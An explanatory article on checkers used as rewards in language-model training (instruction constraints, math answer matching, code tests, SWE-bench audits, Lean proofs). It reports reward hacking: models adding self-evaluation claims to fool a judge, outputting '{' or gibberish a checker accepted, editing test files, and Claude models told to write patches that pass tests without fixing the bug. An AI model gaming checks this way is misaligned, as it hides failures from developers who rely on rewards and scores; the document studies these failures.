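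The constraint itself causes some loss of quality. Pyatkin and colleagues give the example of a tiramisu recipe that uses no word twice, which nobody could write well. But this doesn't explain the drop in quality that Yoon and colleagues found when they trained models with checker rewards. Across five setups with small models, average constraint satisfaction rose from 27.0% to 44.9%, and average quality fell from 4.51 to 2.96. Quality fell by 1.26 points even on prompts where the model had already satisfied the constraints before training.

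Responses also became shorter. For Qwen3-1.7B, the average length fell from 485 tokens to 152. Many constraints are easy to satisfy with a short answer, and a word limit is a clear example. The caption "Air scatters the sun's blue wavelengths more than its red ones, so" passes the checker above, although it stops in the middle of a sentence. If a rule required a full stop at the end, the model could put one after "so" or write a complete sentence that leaves out the explanation.

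Some constraints have no adequate rule. To check the constraint "use a formal tone", a developer might ban contractions and exclamation marks. That rule would pass "Yo, the air is messing with the blue bits" and fail a formal report that quotes a witness saying "I don't know". A longer list of banned words would change which responses the rule gets wrong, but it would still make errors because tone depends on how words are used in context.

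Constraints can also conflict. Zhou and colleagues mention a request for five paragraphs in fewer than 20 words. Five paragraphs of three words each would pass both checks, but hardly any user would want them. If the prompt requires both all capitals and all lowercase, no normal English response can pass both checks. With an all-or-nothing reward, every response gets zero, so the group provides no training signal for GRPO. If the reward instead adds up the verdicts, a response that obeys either instruction gets one point, while a response in ordinary sentences that points out the conflict gets none, so training would discourage what is probably the most helpful reply.

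Developers mostly remove prompts whose constraints conflict. Pyatkin and colleagues kept a list of incompatible constraints, and AutoIF's final rating is meant to catch mismatches such as a request for a news article in two words. This keeps impossible tasks out of the training data, but it also gives the model little practice with the conflicting instructions that users write.

### Combining rules with a judge

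One remedy is to add a reward model that scores the whole response, as Pyatkin and colleagues did. A response that passed the checker gained 1 point if the reward model scored it above 7, roughly the average, and lost 0.5 otherwise. The AlpacaEval score recovered to 31.6, but the IFBench score fell back to 30, keeping only 4.5 of the 19.1 points it had gained. This run lasted 1,100 steps, compared with about 2,000 in a typical run, so the reward model may not account for all of the difference.

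*VerIF* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2025) uses code to check constraints on length, format and keywords, and QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from Alibaba, to judge everything else, including style and content. In a preliminary test, each method had to pick which of two responses followed an instruction better. Code was right 60.6% of the time when the worse response broke a length, format or keyword constraint, and 13.2% of the time when it broke a style or content constraint. QwQ-32B was right 31.5% and 48.1% of the time in the same two cases. It was especially poor at checking keywords and length, which code can count.

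Peng and colleagues started with a Tülu 3 model that had been through instruction tuning but not DPO, and trained it on about 22,000 prompts with an average of 6.2 constraints each. The table shows its strict IFEval score with different checkers.

| Checker used in training | IFEval |
|---|---|
| No further training | 68.4 |
| Code only, ignoring style and content | 74.7 |
| Judge only, for every constraint | 81.7 |
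| Code and judge together | 84.5 |

The low score for code alone partly reflects the training data, in which about 78% of constraints needed the judge. The model's AlpacaEval score rose from 7.9 to 22.0, whereas the score of Pyatkin and colleagues' model fell. But the two models had very different starting points, and a second model trained with VerIF fell from 16.6 to 15.5. The reward averages one pass-or-fail score from the code and one from the judge, so passing one can partly offset failing the other. For example, a formal response that breaks the word limit scores the same as an informal one that meets it.

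The QwQ-32B judge used eight Nvidia H800 chips and took about 180 seconds to score a batch of 512 responses, roughly 80% of the time for each training step. Peng and colleagues then trained a judge with 7 billion parameters on 130,000 of QwQ-32B's judgements. It needed one chip and 120 seconds per batch, a twelfth of the chip time. The model trained with the smaller judge scored 80.0 on IFEval, compared with 84.5 with QwQ-32B as the judge.

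A language model acting as a judge can be fooled in ways that a word counter can't. *AdvancedIF* (2025) trains models with a judge that grades each response against a list of criteria. Early in its experiments, the models began adding claims such as "all instructions are followed" to their responses, and the judge rewarded these responses more than they deserved. The developers added two criteria, one against self-evaluation and similar artefacts and one against incomplete final sentences. They report that this solved the problem in their experiments.

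Yoon and colleagues tried to preserve answer quality without a judge. Their method, CALIF, uses the original model to measure how probable the response is given only the request. "No. 0 1 2 3 4," is an improbable answer to most questions. Simply rewarding high probability failed because repetitive text is also highly probable. Qwen3-1.7B's responses grew to an average of 1,677 tokens, and their quality score fell to 1.91.

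CALIF therefore gives a bonus only to responses whose probability falls in a middle range. Before training, the original model answers each prompt once with the constraints and once without them, and the probabilities of these two answers set the lower and upper limits. A response within the range gets a bonus of 0.1 if it satisfies at least one constraint. A response below the range gets only the checker's reward, and one above it gets nothing. Across the five setups, average quality stayed close to its original level, at 4.59, and constraint satisfaction rose to 34.6%, a gain less than half as large as with checker rewards alone.

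For the Tülu 3 model, Yoon and colleagues also tried using a larger LLM judge to determine the bonus. Training with the judge led to slightly higher quality than CALIF (5.43 against 5.23) but lower constraint satisfaction (26.9% against 29.8%). The quality comparison favours the judge because its training reward used the same grading instructions as the final evaluation.

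## Matching an answer to a reference answer

A rule for length or format needs only the response, but most checkers for mathematics problems also need a stored reference answer. They accept a response if its final answer is equivalent to the reference. This method also suits other questions with short answers, such as a date, a chemical formula or a multiple-choice option. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, calls the method "simple but brittle", because a model can solve the problem but write the answer in a form that the checker doesn't recognise.

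### Extracting, normalising and comparing

The program first has to find the final answer. A long response may contain several candidates, including some that the model tried and abandoned. *xVerify* (Chen, Yu and colleagues, 2025) defines extraction as scoring each candidate for how well it fits the question and keeping the best. Most checkers use a simpler convention in which the model is prompted to put its final answer in a box and the program reads the last box. If the model works out 12 but writes 21 in the box, the program compares only the 21 with the reference answer.

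Next, the program normalises both answers, for instance by deleting spaces and dollar signs and turning a typeset fraction into plain text, and then compares them. One checker that Xin audited tests in turn whether the texts are identical, whether the numbers are within 0.01% of each other, and whether SymPy, an algebra library, finds the expressions equal. The table shows what each test should return by itself.

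| Reference | Answer in the response | Same text | Within 0.01% | Equal by algebra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 1/2 | yes | yes | yes |
| 1/2 | 0.5 | no | yes | yes |
| 1/3 | 12/36 | no | yes | yes |
| 1/3 | 1/3. (with a full stop) | no, unless normalising removes the full stop | depends on the parser | depends on the parser |
| 1/3 | 0.333 | no | no: 0.1% too low | no |
| 2x + 2 | 2(x + 1) | no | no numbers to compare | yes |
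| 10,000 | 10,001 | no | yes | no |

The table applies only if the program can read both answers. But Xin's three-stage checker stopped with a parsing error on all 2,062 of the audit's unreduced fractions (fractions like 12/36). Math-Verify, a widely used library from Hugging Face, accepted all of them in its default setting.

The last row is a false positive caused by the relative tolerance, which allows a larger error for a larger number. When Xin changed whole-number answers by one, the three-stage checker rejected every altered answer if the reference was below 10,000 and accepted every one if it was 10,000 or more. The overall false-positive rate on these answers, 16.0%, doesn't show this threshold. If the reference is 10,000, an answer of 10,001 may be close enough for a measured distance, but it is wrong for the number of ways to arrange some objects. A fixed tolerance can be too loose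 for small numbers, since a tolerance of 0.001 would accept 0.0005 in place of 0.001. The right tolerance also depends on the question, and even 0.333 is correct if the question asks for three decimal places.

### An audit with equivalent answers

To test for false negatives, Xin used equivalent rewrites of 4,990 reference answers. Four checker configurations judged these rewrites and the deliberately wrong answers, producing 307,420 verdicts in total.

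| Checker | Equivalent answers accepted | Largest source of failures |
|---|---|---|
| Text normaliser from the DeepSeek-Math project | 95.2% | spaces and punctuation (50.3%) |
| Three-stage checker | 87.3% | unreduced fractions (52.0%) |
| Math-Verify, default LaTeX setting | 79.9% | spaces and punctuation (93.0%) |
| Math-Verify, plain-expression setting | 53.8% | spaces and punctuation (74.1%) |

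Xin traced such failures to a simple fault that a developer could fix with a little extra normalising: Math-Verify would accept an expression and then reject the same expression followed by a full stop. Earlier work had blamed the difficulty of parsing LaTeX, the standard language for typesetting mathematics. The two Math-Verify settings also disagreed on 49.9% of the pairs, so two teams could use the same library on the same model and publish quite different scores.

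The audit included no training runs, and these percentages don't measure how often the checkers would err in training. About half of the rewrites for the default setting tested spaces and punctuation, and real models don't produce each kind of rewrite equally often. Xin also scored each checker only on the forms it is supposed to handle, so the four sets of answers differ somewhat. Without the 2,000 reference answers that Xin made up to cover rare forms, acceptance ranged from 57.5% to 88.3%.

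### Correct answers that rules reject

Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, tested three rule-based checkers on model-written answers to problems from four mathematics datasets. They treated GPT-4o's verdicts as the truth after finding that these agreed closely with two human annotators. On responses from a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model, almost every answer the rules accepted was correct, and average recall was between 0.86 and 0.93, depending on the checker. On a set of general science questions, where answers are more varied, recall was between 0.35 and 0.58.

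Some of the rejected answers could only be recognised as correct with mathematical knowledge. In one problem, the reference was π/4 and the model answered 45°, which is the same angle. In another, the reference used the symbol for the number of ways to choose four things from n, and the model wrote out the formula. Recall was lower for stronger models. Huang and colleagues suggest that this is because these models solve harder problems with more complex answers. A rule checker that works well at the start of training could therefore reject more correct answers as the model improves.

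In *TinyV*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) audited 226,000 rejected responses and found that 38.5% were correct. They counted a response as correct only if two language models both judged it so, and a manual check of 200 such cases found one mistake. The most common cause of rejection was ordinary words in the answer or the reference, followed by formatting and then by differences in notation, such as an interval in place of an inequality.

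The 38.5% is a share of rejected responses, not of correct ones, so it is not a false-negative rate. Xu and colleagues sampled four responses to each of more than 250,000 problems, about a million in all. If the checker accepted nearly all of the other responses, it rejected roughly 10% of the correct ones, which is consistent with the recall that Huang and colleagues measured.

A 10% loss falls heavily on the problems a model has just begun to solve. Xu and colleagues trained models with GRPO on difficult problems, with eight responses to each. At one point early in training, the rules marked all eight responses wrong for 50% of the problems, compared with 35% under a language model's labels. For the 15% of problems that make up the difference, the model had found a correct answer but learned nothing from it, because every response received a reward of zero.

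Developers can avoid these errors by choosing only problems with answers that are easy to check, but the model may then do worse on problems with other kinds of answers. Xu and colleagues wrote a test of 250 problems whose answers are hard to verify. A model trained on problems with simple answers scored 53.0% on it, compared with 58.6% for one trained on problems with more varied answers, even though the same faulty rules supplied the rewards for both. The two training sets may have differed in other ways, so the form of the answers may not explain the whole gap.

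### A model that judges equivalence

A language model can match 45° to π/4 without a rule for converting degrees to radians. Chen and colleagues fine-tuned a family of models, called xVerify, to read a question, a full response and a reference answer and return "correct" or "incorrect". On their test set, the version with 3 billion parameters was right 97.3% of the time, compared with 96.4% for GPT-4o and 65.9% for Math-Verify.

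Much of that gap comes from questions that Math-Verify is poorly suited to check. It scored 53.8% on multiple-choice questions and 29.7% on classification questions, such as whether a review is positive. On mathematics alone, xVerify still led, but by much less, with 96.2% against 86.7% for Math-Verify.

Accuracy also combines two kinds of error that affect training differently. *VerifyBench* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested checkers on 3,989 expert-level questions in mathematics, physics, chemistry and biology, each with one long response labelled by humans. The table shows results for two models that read the full response and gave a verdict of at most eight tokens.

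| Checker | Accuracy | Recall | Recall on mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| xVerify, 8 billion parameters | 90.0% | 85.5% | 55.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a general model | 83.5% | 93.7% | 92.0% |

Since 45% of the responses were correct, these figures imply that xVerify accepted about 6% of wrong answers and the general model about 25%. The general model would therefore reward many more errors, but xVerify would reject almost half of the correct mathematics answers, which is the problem model-based checkers were supposed to fix. Small changes in the set-up also matter. When Li and colleagues let the general model write up to 4,000 tokens, its accuracy hardly changed but its recall fell to 75.9%.

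A separate benchmark with the same name, *VerifyBench* (2025), includes a subset of hard cases. According to Gupta and Joshi, general language models lost about 20 points of accuracy on these cases, and the best systems lost about 8.

Huang and colleagues tried a hybrid in which an ordinary reasoning model of 1.5 billion parameters reviewed only the answers that the rules rejected. In a fixed test on rejected answers from the same dataset, the model recovered only half of the correct ones, and 30% of the answers it accepted were wrong. Training with the hybrid still led to a higher average score on six mathematics benchmarks than training with rules alone (57.3 compared with 55.0), but it took 25.7% more time.

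TinyV, the reviewer that Xu and colleagues trained, added only 6% to the training time. It also has 1.5 billion parameters, but it returns a verdict without reasoning first. Its overall gain of 2.6 points for Qwen2.5-7B came almost entirely from one of the four benchmarks:

| Checker used in training | Hard-to-verify problems | MATH | AMC | Olympiad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules | 58.6 | 72.4 | 44.6 | 31.7 |
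| Rules, then TinyV | 68.7 | 73.4 | 43.4 | 32.4 |

The average gain across the three standard benchmarks was 0.2 points. A second model, already specialised in mathematics, gained 1.6 points on them. Xu and colleagues used a language model to grade the hard-to-verify problems, but they scored the standard benchmarks with the same rules that had rejected correct answers in training. This may hide part of the benefit, because training with TinyV puts less pressure on a model to write answers in the form the rules accept, so the model could lose points for notation.

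### A better checker that training exploited

To reduce the reviewer's mistakes, Huang and colleagues fine-tuned it on about 20,000 examples of reasoning that reached the same verdict as GPT-4o. On answers that the rules had rejected, average precision rose from 0.68 to 0.73 and recall from 0.49 to 0.62.

They then used the fine-tuned reviewer in a hybrid to train Qwen2.5-7B. At each saved stage of training, they sampled responses to 1,000 training problems and compared the checker's reward with an oracle reward based on GPT-4o's grades. The two stayed close for about 450 steps. Then the checker's reward rose sharply, while the oracle reward eventually fell steeply and the model's benchmark scores collapsed. The model had learned to answer with a single character such as "{" or with long stretches of gibberish, which the checker accepted as equivalent to the reference. The best saved version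 scored 55.6, barely above the 55.0 from rules alone.

The same thing happened with two other training sets. With the general science set, the model scored 35.9% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, slightly below the 36.4% it scored before any training. Training with rules alone had raised the score to 41.4%, even though the rules rejected about half of the correct answers.

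Huang and colleagues also tested the checkers directly with wrong answers like those the model had discovered. The reviewer accepted empty symbols 23.6% of the time before fine-tuning and 29.5% afterwards. Its acceptance rate rose from 21.7% to 35.0% for answers that opened with a phrase such as "As an AI assistant, I know the answer is correct", but fell from 20.8% to 10.6% for gibberish. The original reviewer was therefore vulnerable too, yet the model never exploited it in training. Huang and colleagues suggest that the model was too weak to do so. That explanation is not entirely satisfying, because the same model did exploit the fine-tuned version, and they report training with the original reviewer on only one dataset.

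Fine-tuning does not always have this result. The 3-billion-parameter xVerify accepted at most 1.1% of the trick answers in the main categories. When Huang and colleagues used it as the reviewer in training, its reward stayed within 0.004 of the oracle reward throughout. They attribute this to xVerify giving its verdict directly, because a misleading answer has more text to influence when a checker writes out its reasoning first. Another fine-tuned checker reasons in writing and accepted many of the trick answers, but training with it went well, with a score of 57.0. The format of the verdict may therefore affect the risk without determining whether training goes well.

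### Why accuracy on a fixed set buys little

A much more accurate checker can improve training only slightly, even when the model doesn't exploit it. Gupta and Joshi report that xVerify, used as a reward, improved on Math-Verify by only 0.8 points, although it was a much better classifier.

This is partly because a model adapts to its checker. If Math-Verify rejects answers without a box, the model soon learns to add one, a behaviour Gupta and Joshi cite. Those errors count against Math-Verify every time it is tested on a fixed set of answers, but they become rarer during training, with little harm to the model's mathematics.

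GRPO also works when only some of the correct responses pass. If four of eight responses are correct and the checker rejects one of them, the other three still get a positive advantage, so the model learns to solve the problem anyway. Correcting the checker's mistake would improve its accuracy more than it would improve the model's learning. The correction matters much more when the rejected response is the only correct one, as it often was in the early training that Xu and colleagues studied.

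A fixed test set also leaves out most of the answers that a model might try. If no response in the set is just "{", a checker can score 97% whether or not it accepts that answer. During training, one accidental reward for "{" makes the model more likely to give that answer again and earn more rewards, until "{" makes up most of the responses it gives.

Accuracy on a fixed set is still somewhat useful for filtering out poor checkers. According to Gupta and Joshi's summary of experiments from the 2025 *VerifyBench*, training with judges that were at most 81% accurate made a model worse, while training with judges that were at least 92% accurate improved it. Above that level, a developer would learn more from comparing the checker with an oracle on responses from the model being trained.

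### Wrong reference answers

If the reference answer is wrong, even a perfect equivalence test rejects the correct answer and accepts the mistaken one. If the model never produces the mistaken answer, every response fails and GRPO gets no training signal from the problem. If the model sometimes produces it, training reinforces the mistake.

Such mistakes can be common. Gupta and Joshi cite a sample of database-query tasks in which 62% had annotation errors. The opposite mistake also occurs. In the same study, 16.4% of the collected answers that a model had supposedly got wrong were correct, because the reference was incomplete or the equivalence test had failed. Rechecking the labels was the only remedy that worked against wrong references in training.

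A language model judge that sees the question can sometimes notice that the reference answer is wrong. The two models that Xu and colleagues used as annotators identified three questions with wrong references. But such judges are usually told to compare the answer with the reference and not to solve the question, so a judge that follows this instruction closely will repeat the reference's error.

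### Correct answers from flawed reasoning

An answer checker compares only the model's final answer with the reference, so faulty reasoning can pass. Suppose a model simplifies 16/64 by crossing out the two sixes, which leaves 1/4. The answer is correct, but the same method turns 12/24 into 1/4, when the right answer is 1/2. Lucky guesses are more likely to pass on multiple-choice questions, where a model that guesses among four options will be right a quarter of the time.

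*FAPO* (2025) calls these responses "flawed positives" and found that they made up 20% to 40% of the correct responses from various models. In a simulated training experiment, they were most common early on and became much rarer later. *FAPO* argues that they help at first, because they give some signal to a model that can't yet reason reliably, but later hold it back by reinforcing unreliable methods. If so, rejecting every flawed solution from the start could slow learning, even when the goal is valid reasoning.

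*VeriLogic* (2026) rewards the answer and the proof separately. For a logic problem, the model works through the cases in which a statement is true, false or unknown, and submits a proof for the true and false cases. If the model correctly judges a statement true but its proof fails, it gets credit for the judgement but not for the proof, and it loses the reward for consistency between its reasoning, proof and decision. An "unknown" judgement has no proof to check, and failing to prove a statement true or false doesn't count as evidence that it is unknown. The method depends on proofs that a program can test, and it doesn't check every step the model writes in ordinary language.

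## Running code against tests

An execution checker runs a model's code and tests what it does, since two correct programs may have hardly a line in common.

### From a program to a reward

Suppose a prompt asks for a Python function that returns the second-largest distinct number in a list. The checker works in five steps:

1. It extracts the code from the response, usually from a marked block.
2. It loads the code into a sandbox, an isolated environment in which a faulty program can't damage the machine. The sandbox should also keep the test files out of reach, since some models learn to edit them.
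3. It runs the code on each test input under limits on time and memory. One problem in *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (2022), which describes DeepMind's system for programming contests, allows two seconds and 256 megabytes.
4. It compares each output with the expected one.
5. It combines the results into a reward.

The prompt may show a few examples, but the checker keeps most of its tests hidden. Otherwise a program could store the expected outputs and return them without solving the problem.

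Developers choose how to combine test results into a reward. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* used MBPP, a set of basic Python problems with three tests each, and rewarded the share of tests passed. A program that failed to run got 0, and a response without a marked code block got −0.25, even if it contained a correct program.

### Passing the tests and being correct

A program passes if it gives the expected output on every tested input. It is correct if it does what the task requires on every input the task allows. This function passes three reasonable tests and is wrong:

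```
def second_largest(numbers):
    return sorted(numbers)[-2]
```

| Test | Input | Expected | Returned | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 2, 3 | 2 | 2 | pass |
| 2 | 7, 4, 9, 1 | 7 | 7 | pass |
| 3 | −5, −2 | −5 | −5 | pass |
| 4 | 8, 8, 3 | 3 | 8 | fail |

The function sorts the list and returns the second number from the end, which is wrong when the largest number appears twice. With only the first three tests, the function gets the full reward every time the model writes it. Adding the fourth test reduces the reward to zero if the program must pass every test, or to 0.75 if the reward is the share of tests passed.

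The fourth test is fair only because the prompt asks for a *distinct* number. Without that word, 8 would be a reasonable answer, and the test would produce a false negative. Tests can also require details that the prompt doesn't specify, such as the wording of an error message or the name of a helper function.

A flaky test can pass on one run and fail on another with the same code, because its result depends on something else, such as timing or a random number. If each of 50 tests has an independent 1% chance of failing a correct program, the program passes all of them only about 60% of the time. If all eight programs in a GRPO group are correct but one fails by accident, that program gets an advantage of −2.65 and the others get +0.38, so training makes the model less likely to write a correct program it should have been rewarded for.

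Developers can find many flaky tests by running a known solution several times. This won't catch a test that always passes on one machine and always fails on another. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) mentions that some tests in the original SWE-bench, a benchmark of software repairs, could fail because of the operating system or Python version.

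### Early measurements of weak tests

*Automatic Unit Test Data Generation and Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning for Code Synthesis* (2023) describes two early uses of execution in training. CompCoder rewarded code that compiled, and CodeRL rewarded code that passed unit tests. *CodeRL* (2022) gave a program −1.0 if it didn't compile, −0.6 if it crashed, −0.3 if it failed any test and +1.0 if it passed them all.

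CodeRL compared each program's score with that of a baseline program, which the model wrote by always choosing its most likely next token. A program that failed a test could therefore get a positive signal if the baseline crashed. CodeRL also trained a second model to predict the test outcome and used its predictions to give each token its own signal.

AlphaCode's developers measured how often programs that passed the tests were wrong. For each dataset, they picked 50 problems that a one-billion-parameter model had solved and read one passing solution to each.

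| Dataset | Tests per problem | Wrong | Wrong or too slow |
|---|---|---|---|
| APPS | 21.0 | 60% | 70% |
| HumanEval | 7.8 | 30% | not applicable |
| CodeContests, original tests | 12.4 | 62% | 88% |
| CodeContests, with added tests | 203.7 | 4% | 46% |

The paper calls the third column a false-positive rate, but it is the share of accepted programs that are wrong, or one minus precision. That share depends partly on how many attempts the model made. For CodeContests, the model made a million attempts at each problem, which gave wrong programs many chances to pass.

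The developers created the added tests by making small changes to existing inputs, such as swapping characters or increasing a number. They ran 30 correct solutions on each new input and kept it only if all 30 gave the same output. They also removed evaluation problems with fewer than five tests or only one expected output, since a program that always prints "YES" might pass those. After these changes, few wrong programs passed, but 42% of the accepted solutions were correct programs that ran too slowly.

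EvalPlus, a 2023 project, expanded HumanEval's tests 80-fold. According to Gupta and Joshi, the added tests lowered pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts passes, by up to 19.3–28.9%. Earlier scores had therefore counted many wrong programs as correct.

### Tests from real software projects

SWE-bench, released in 2023, tests models on repairs to 12 open-source Python projects. The model reads a problem report and the project's code from before the repair, then writes a patch (a set of changes to the code). Hidden tests check whether the patch fixes the problem and leaves other functions working. OpenAI worked with engineers to review 1,699 of the tasks and released the best 500 in 2024 as SWE-bench Verified.

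In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified. It had audited 138 tasks that its o3 model didn't solve consistently over 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of them. In 35.5% of the tasks, the tests required a particular implementation. In another 18.8%, the tests checked functions that the task description didn't mention.

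In one task from Pylint, a tool that checks Python code, the original developers had added a function called `get_annotation`, and the tests imported it by name. The task description never gave that name, so a valid repair that used any other name failed. In a task from the algebra library SymPy, the original patch fixed three problems and the tests covered all three, but the description mentioned only one.

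OpenAI audited only tasks that a model often failed, so the 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. It amounts to about 82 of the 500 tasks, or 16%. The audit was also designed to explain failures, so it is weak evidence about how often the tests accept wrong patches.

A model that has memorized the original repair can pass tests that check for details missing from the task description. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the description didn't mention, and the model's written reasoning included information about when the project had introduced it. Every leading model that OpenAI tested could reproduce some original repairs or exact details of task descriptions. Higher scores might therefore reflect more exposure to the benchmark instead of better programming.

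OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, but later withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken. Some tests were too strict, while others checked too little and let incomplete repairs pass. Engineers chose insufficient testing as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, compared with 4.1% in a review led by AI agents.

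### Wrong patches that pass

A patch can fix the reported problem and break something the tests don't cover. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) gives an example from SymPy, which was wrongly rejecting some ordinary points as having imaginary coordinates. One patch passed the tests, but it also made SymPy accept a point with a coordinate that really was imaginary.

Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, searched for such gaps. For each of 49 SWE-bench Verified tasks, Rajan gave Claude Sonnet 4 the problem, the tests and the first 30 lines of the reference patch, and told it to write patches that passed the tests without solving the problem. Rajan then ran the passing patches and the reference patch on further inputs to see whether they behaved differently.

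On 11 of the 49 tasks (22.4%), a patch that behaved differently from the reference passed the tests. One patch applied certain security settings only when the file names exactly matched those in the test. When Rajan repeated the attack with the newer Claude Sonnet 5.5, the share rose to an average of 57.8% over three runs, so the rate depends on the attacker as well as on the tests.

The first version of Rajan's paper gave a rate of 28.6%, and other work still quotes a similar figure. Rajan lowered it after finding that, on three of the tasks, every passing patch labelled wrong was actually the correct repair. The lower figure may still include valid patches, because a patch can differ from the reference without being wrong. Counting only differences on inputs mentioned in the problem report gives 8.2% for Sonnet 4 and 21.8% for Sonnet 5.5. Another audit, cited in *RoboBugBench* (2026), found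 at least one incorrect passing patch for 77% of SWE-bench Verified tasks.

These searches show which patches the tests would accept, but not how often a model in training writes them. Rajan therefore also examined patches from the SWE-smith project, which had fine-tuned a model on 5,016 test-passing attempts at software tasks. Of 873 patches that Rajan could compare with the reference, 19.4% behaved differently from it on a case that the problem report described. A language model judged 6.9% to be wrong repairs, and a second model's review gave a range of 6.4% to 10.5%, but no person labelled these cases.

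One wrong repair contained a special rule for the exact value in the test. Another loaded only 400 of the 589 components it should have. In a newer training set from NVIDIA, Rajan found wrong repairs in 2.3% of 384 rewarded attempts.

Estimates also depend on how much evidence a reviewer requires. For DeepSWE, a newer benchmark, Rajan confirmed that 12 of 1,344 passing patches (0.9%) were wrong. This is a lower bound, because Rajan counted a patch only if it behaved differently on a stated requirement and three model reviews all found it wrong. Another audit, TestJack, rejected 43.5% of passing attempts on the same benchmark. The two audits also covered different models and attempts.

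### Tests written by a model

Developers can ask a language model to write the missing tests, but these tests often reject correct programs. Rajan had Sonnet 4 write tests to block the known bad patches. Of the 105 tests that gave a clear result, 65 (61.9%) failed on the reference patch. Some imported code from the wrong place, and one required the opposite of the function's documented behaviour.

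Rajan also used an LLM judge to assess whether each new test would block its target. Running the tests gave a conclusive result in 61 of the cases the judge classified as blocked, and the judge was right in only 31 of them. In one run, it classified seven of eight vulnerable tasks as repaired, but running the tests confirmed only one repair.

Running each new test on the reference patch removes the plainly broken ones, but the remaining tests may still be too specific to that patch. *SWE-ABS* (2026) creates plausible wrong patches that pass the existing tests, then writes tests to reject them. According to *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026), the SWE-ABS developers inspected the new tests for all 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks and found that 53 tasks had tests tied to details of the reference patch. After they revised or removed those tests, the stronger suite rejected 2,184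 of 11,041 patches that had previously passed.

Making tests less specific can also lead them to accept more wrong patches. In *Harvesting SWE Benchmarks from Wild Vibe Coding Sessions* (2026), the first tests written by one model rejected 68.0% of valid patches, and those written by GPT-5.5 rejected 80.9%. Revising the tests reduced these rates to 34.0% and 48.9%, but the share of wrong patches accepted rose by 16.2 and 17.5 percentage points.

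Whether this trade is worthwhile depends on how the tests are used. The share of valid patches that the first model's tests accepted roughly doubled, from 32% to 66%. If its original tests accepted less than about 15% of wrong patches, that share more than doubled, so precision fell. A developer filtering patches for fine-tuning might then prefer the stricter original tests, even though they reject many good patches.

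Model-written tests can also be uninformative. *R2E-Gym* (2025) used such tests to choose among several patches for the same problem. For most problems, fewer than 20% of the tests helped separate correct patches from wrong ones. A few tests passed wrong patches and failed correct ones.

*SWEPatchTest* (2026) uses 82,579 patches for 619 tasks to measure how often tests reject correct patches and accept incorrect ones. According to Rajan, it found that only 9.21% of model-written test suites both accepted the correct patches and rejected the incorrect ones. But *SWEPatchTest* labels a patch correct if it passes the task's official tests, so faults in those tests can make the labels wrong.

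### Training on leaky tests

None of these audits measures how much weak tests harm a model trained on them. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) tested this directly by training the same model with two different sets of tests. Zhang preregistered the study, fixing the main comparison and the standard for judging it before collecting the results.

Zhang trained Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct, a small programming model, with GRPO on 250 MBPP problems for 400 steps, and repeated this with five random seeds for each set of tests. In the "leaky" runs, the model earned a reward when its program passed the original tests, about three per problem. In the otherwise identical "hardened" runs, the program had to pass EvalPlus's extra tests, about 105 per problem, instead of the original ones.

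Zhang then used the extra tests to score both sets of models on 292 problems that they hadn't trained on. The training reward was 8.37 points higher in the leaky runs, but the hardened models scored only 0.20 points higher on the new problems. The 90% confidence interval ran from 0.42 points in favour of the leaky models to 0.74 points in favour of the hardened ones. Before the experiment, Zhang had set 1.5 points as the largest acceptable loss, and the result was within that limit.

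A program counted as a false positive if it passed the original tests but failed the extra ones. About 15% of the rewarded programs in the leaky runs did so, but some of them were correct. Zhang examined all 2,821 false positives and judged 47.57% to be truly wrong, with an uncertainty interval from 36.4% to 60.5%. The others failed for reasons such as faulty extra tests, invalid inputs or time limits. Zhang first put the truly wrong share at 68.84%, then lowered it after finding more faults in the extra tests.

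The model didn't appear to learn to exploit the weak tests. False positives made up 14.5% of rewarded programs in the first quarter of training and 15.2% in the last. The untrained model already made many of the same mistakes. On the problem with the most persistent false positives, all 55 programs judged wrong were different, so the model hadn't settled on one trick. When correct and wrong programs both passed, training also reinforced the correct ones.

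Developers can find many of the weak tests before training. Zhang sampled 16 programs per problem from the untrained model and measured how many of the programs that passed the original tests failed the extra tests. This measure closely predicted which problems would produce false positives in training, with a rank correlation of 0.80 (1 would mean identical rankings). On the problems this audit flagged, 45.9% of rewarded programs were false positives, compared with 2.1% on the rest.

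The small gap is reassuring about average performance in this setting, but it doesn't prove that leaky tests are harmless. With five seeds, Zhang's experiment could miss a real difference of about 0.2 to 1.5 points. Training improved the models by only 2.3 to 2.9 points on new MBPP problems and 1.6 to 1.7 on HumanEval, so a loss of 1.5 points, though small compared with the whole score, would have cancelled much of that improvement.

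Zhang repeated the experiment with two other small models and found the same general pattern of false positives. In a further test, doubling the training to 800 steps didn't increase the share of rewards that went to wrong programs. For one of the models, however, the test would probably have been unable to detect a four-point increase.

Larger models may be better at finding gaps in tests. In Rajan's experiment, Sonnet 5.5 found far more gaps than Sonnet 4, although both had instructions to look for them. Long software tasks also leave more behaviour untested than short MBPP problems. Rajan cites Arctic-SWE, a project that strengthened the tests in three sets of software tasks and reported better training results. The small effect in Zhang's study may therefore not hold for such tasks.

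### Formal proof checking

Tests cover only some inputs, but a formal proof can cover them all. In Lean, a small trusted program called the kernel checks the proof against the formal statement, but it doesn't check whether that statement correctly expresses the intended problem.

The translation can go wrong in unexpected ways. Lean's natural numbers start at 0, so Lean defines 2 − 3 as 0 for them. The claim that n − 1 is less than n is therefore false in Lean when n is 0, because 0 − 1 is also 0. Lean also defines division by zero as 0, so a statement that doesn't exclude zero can have an unintended meaning without causing an error.

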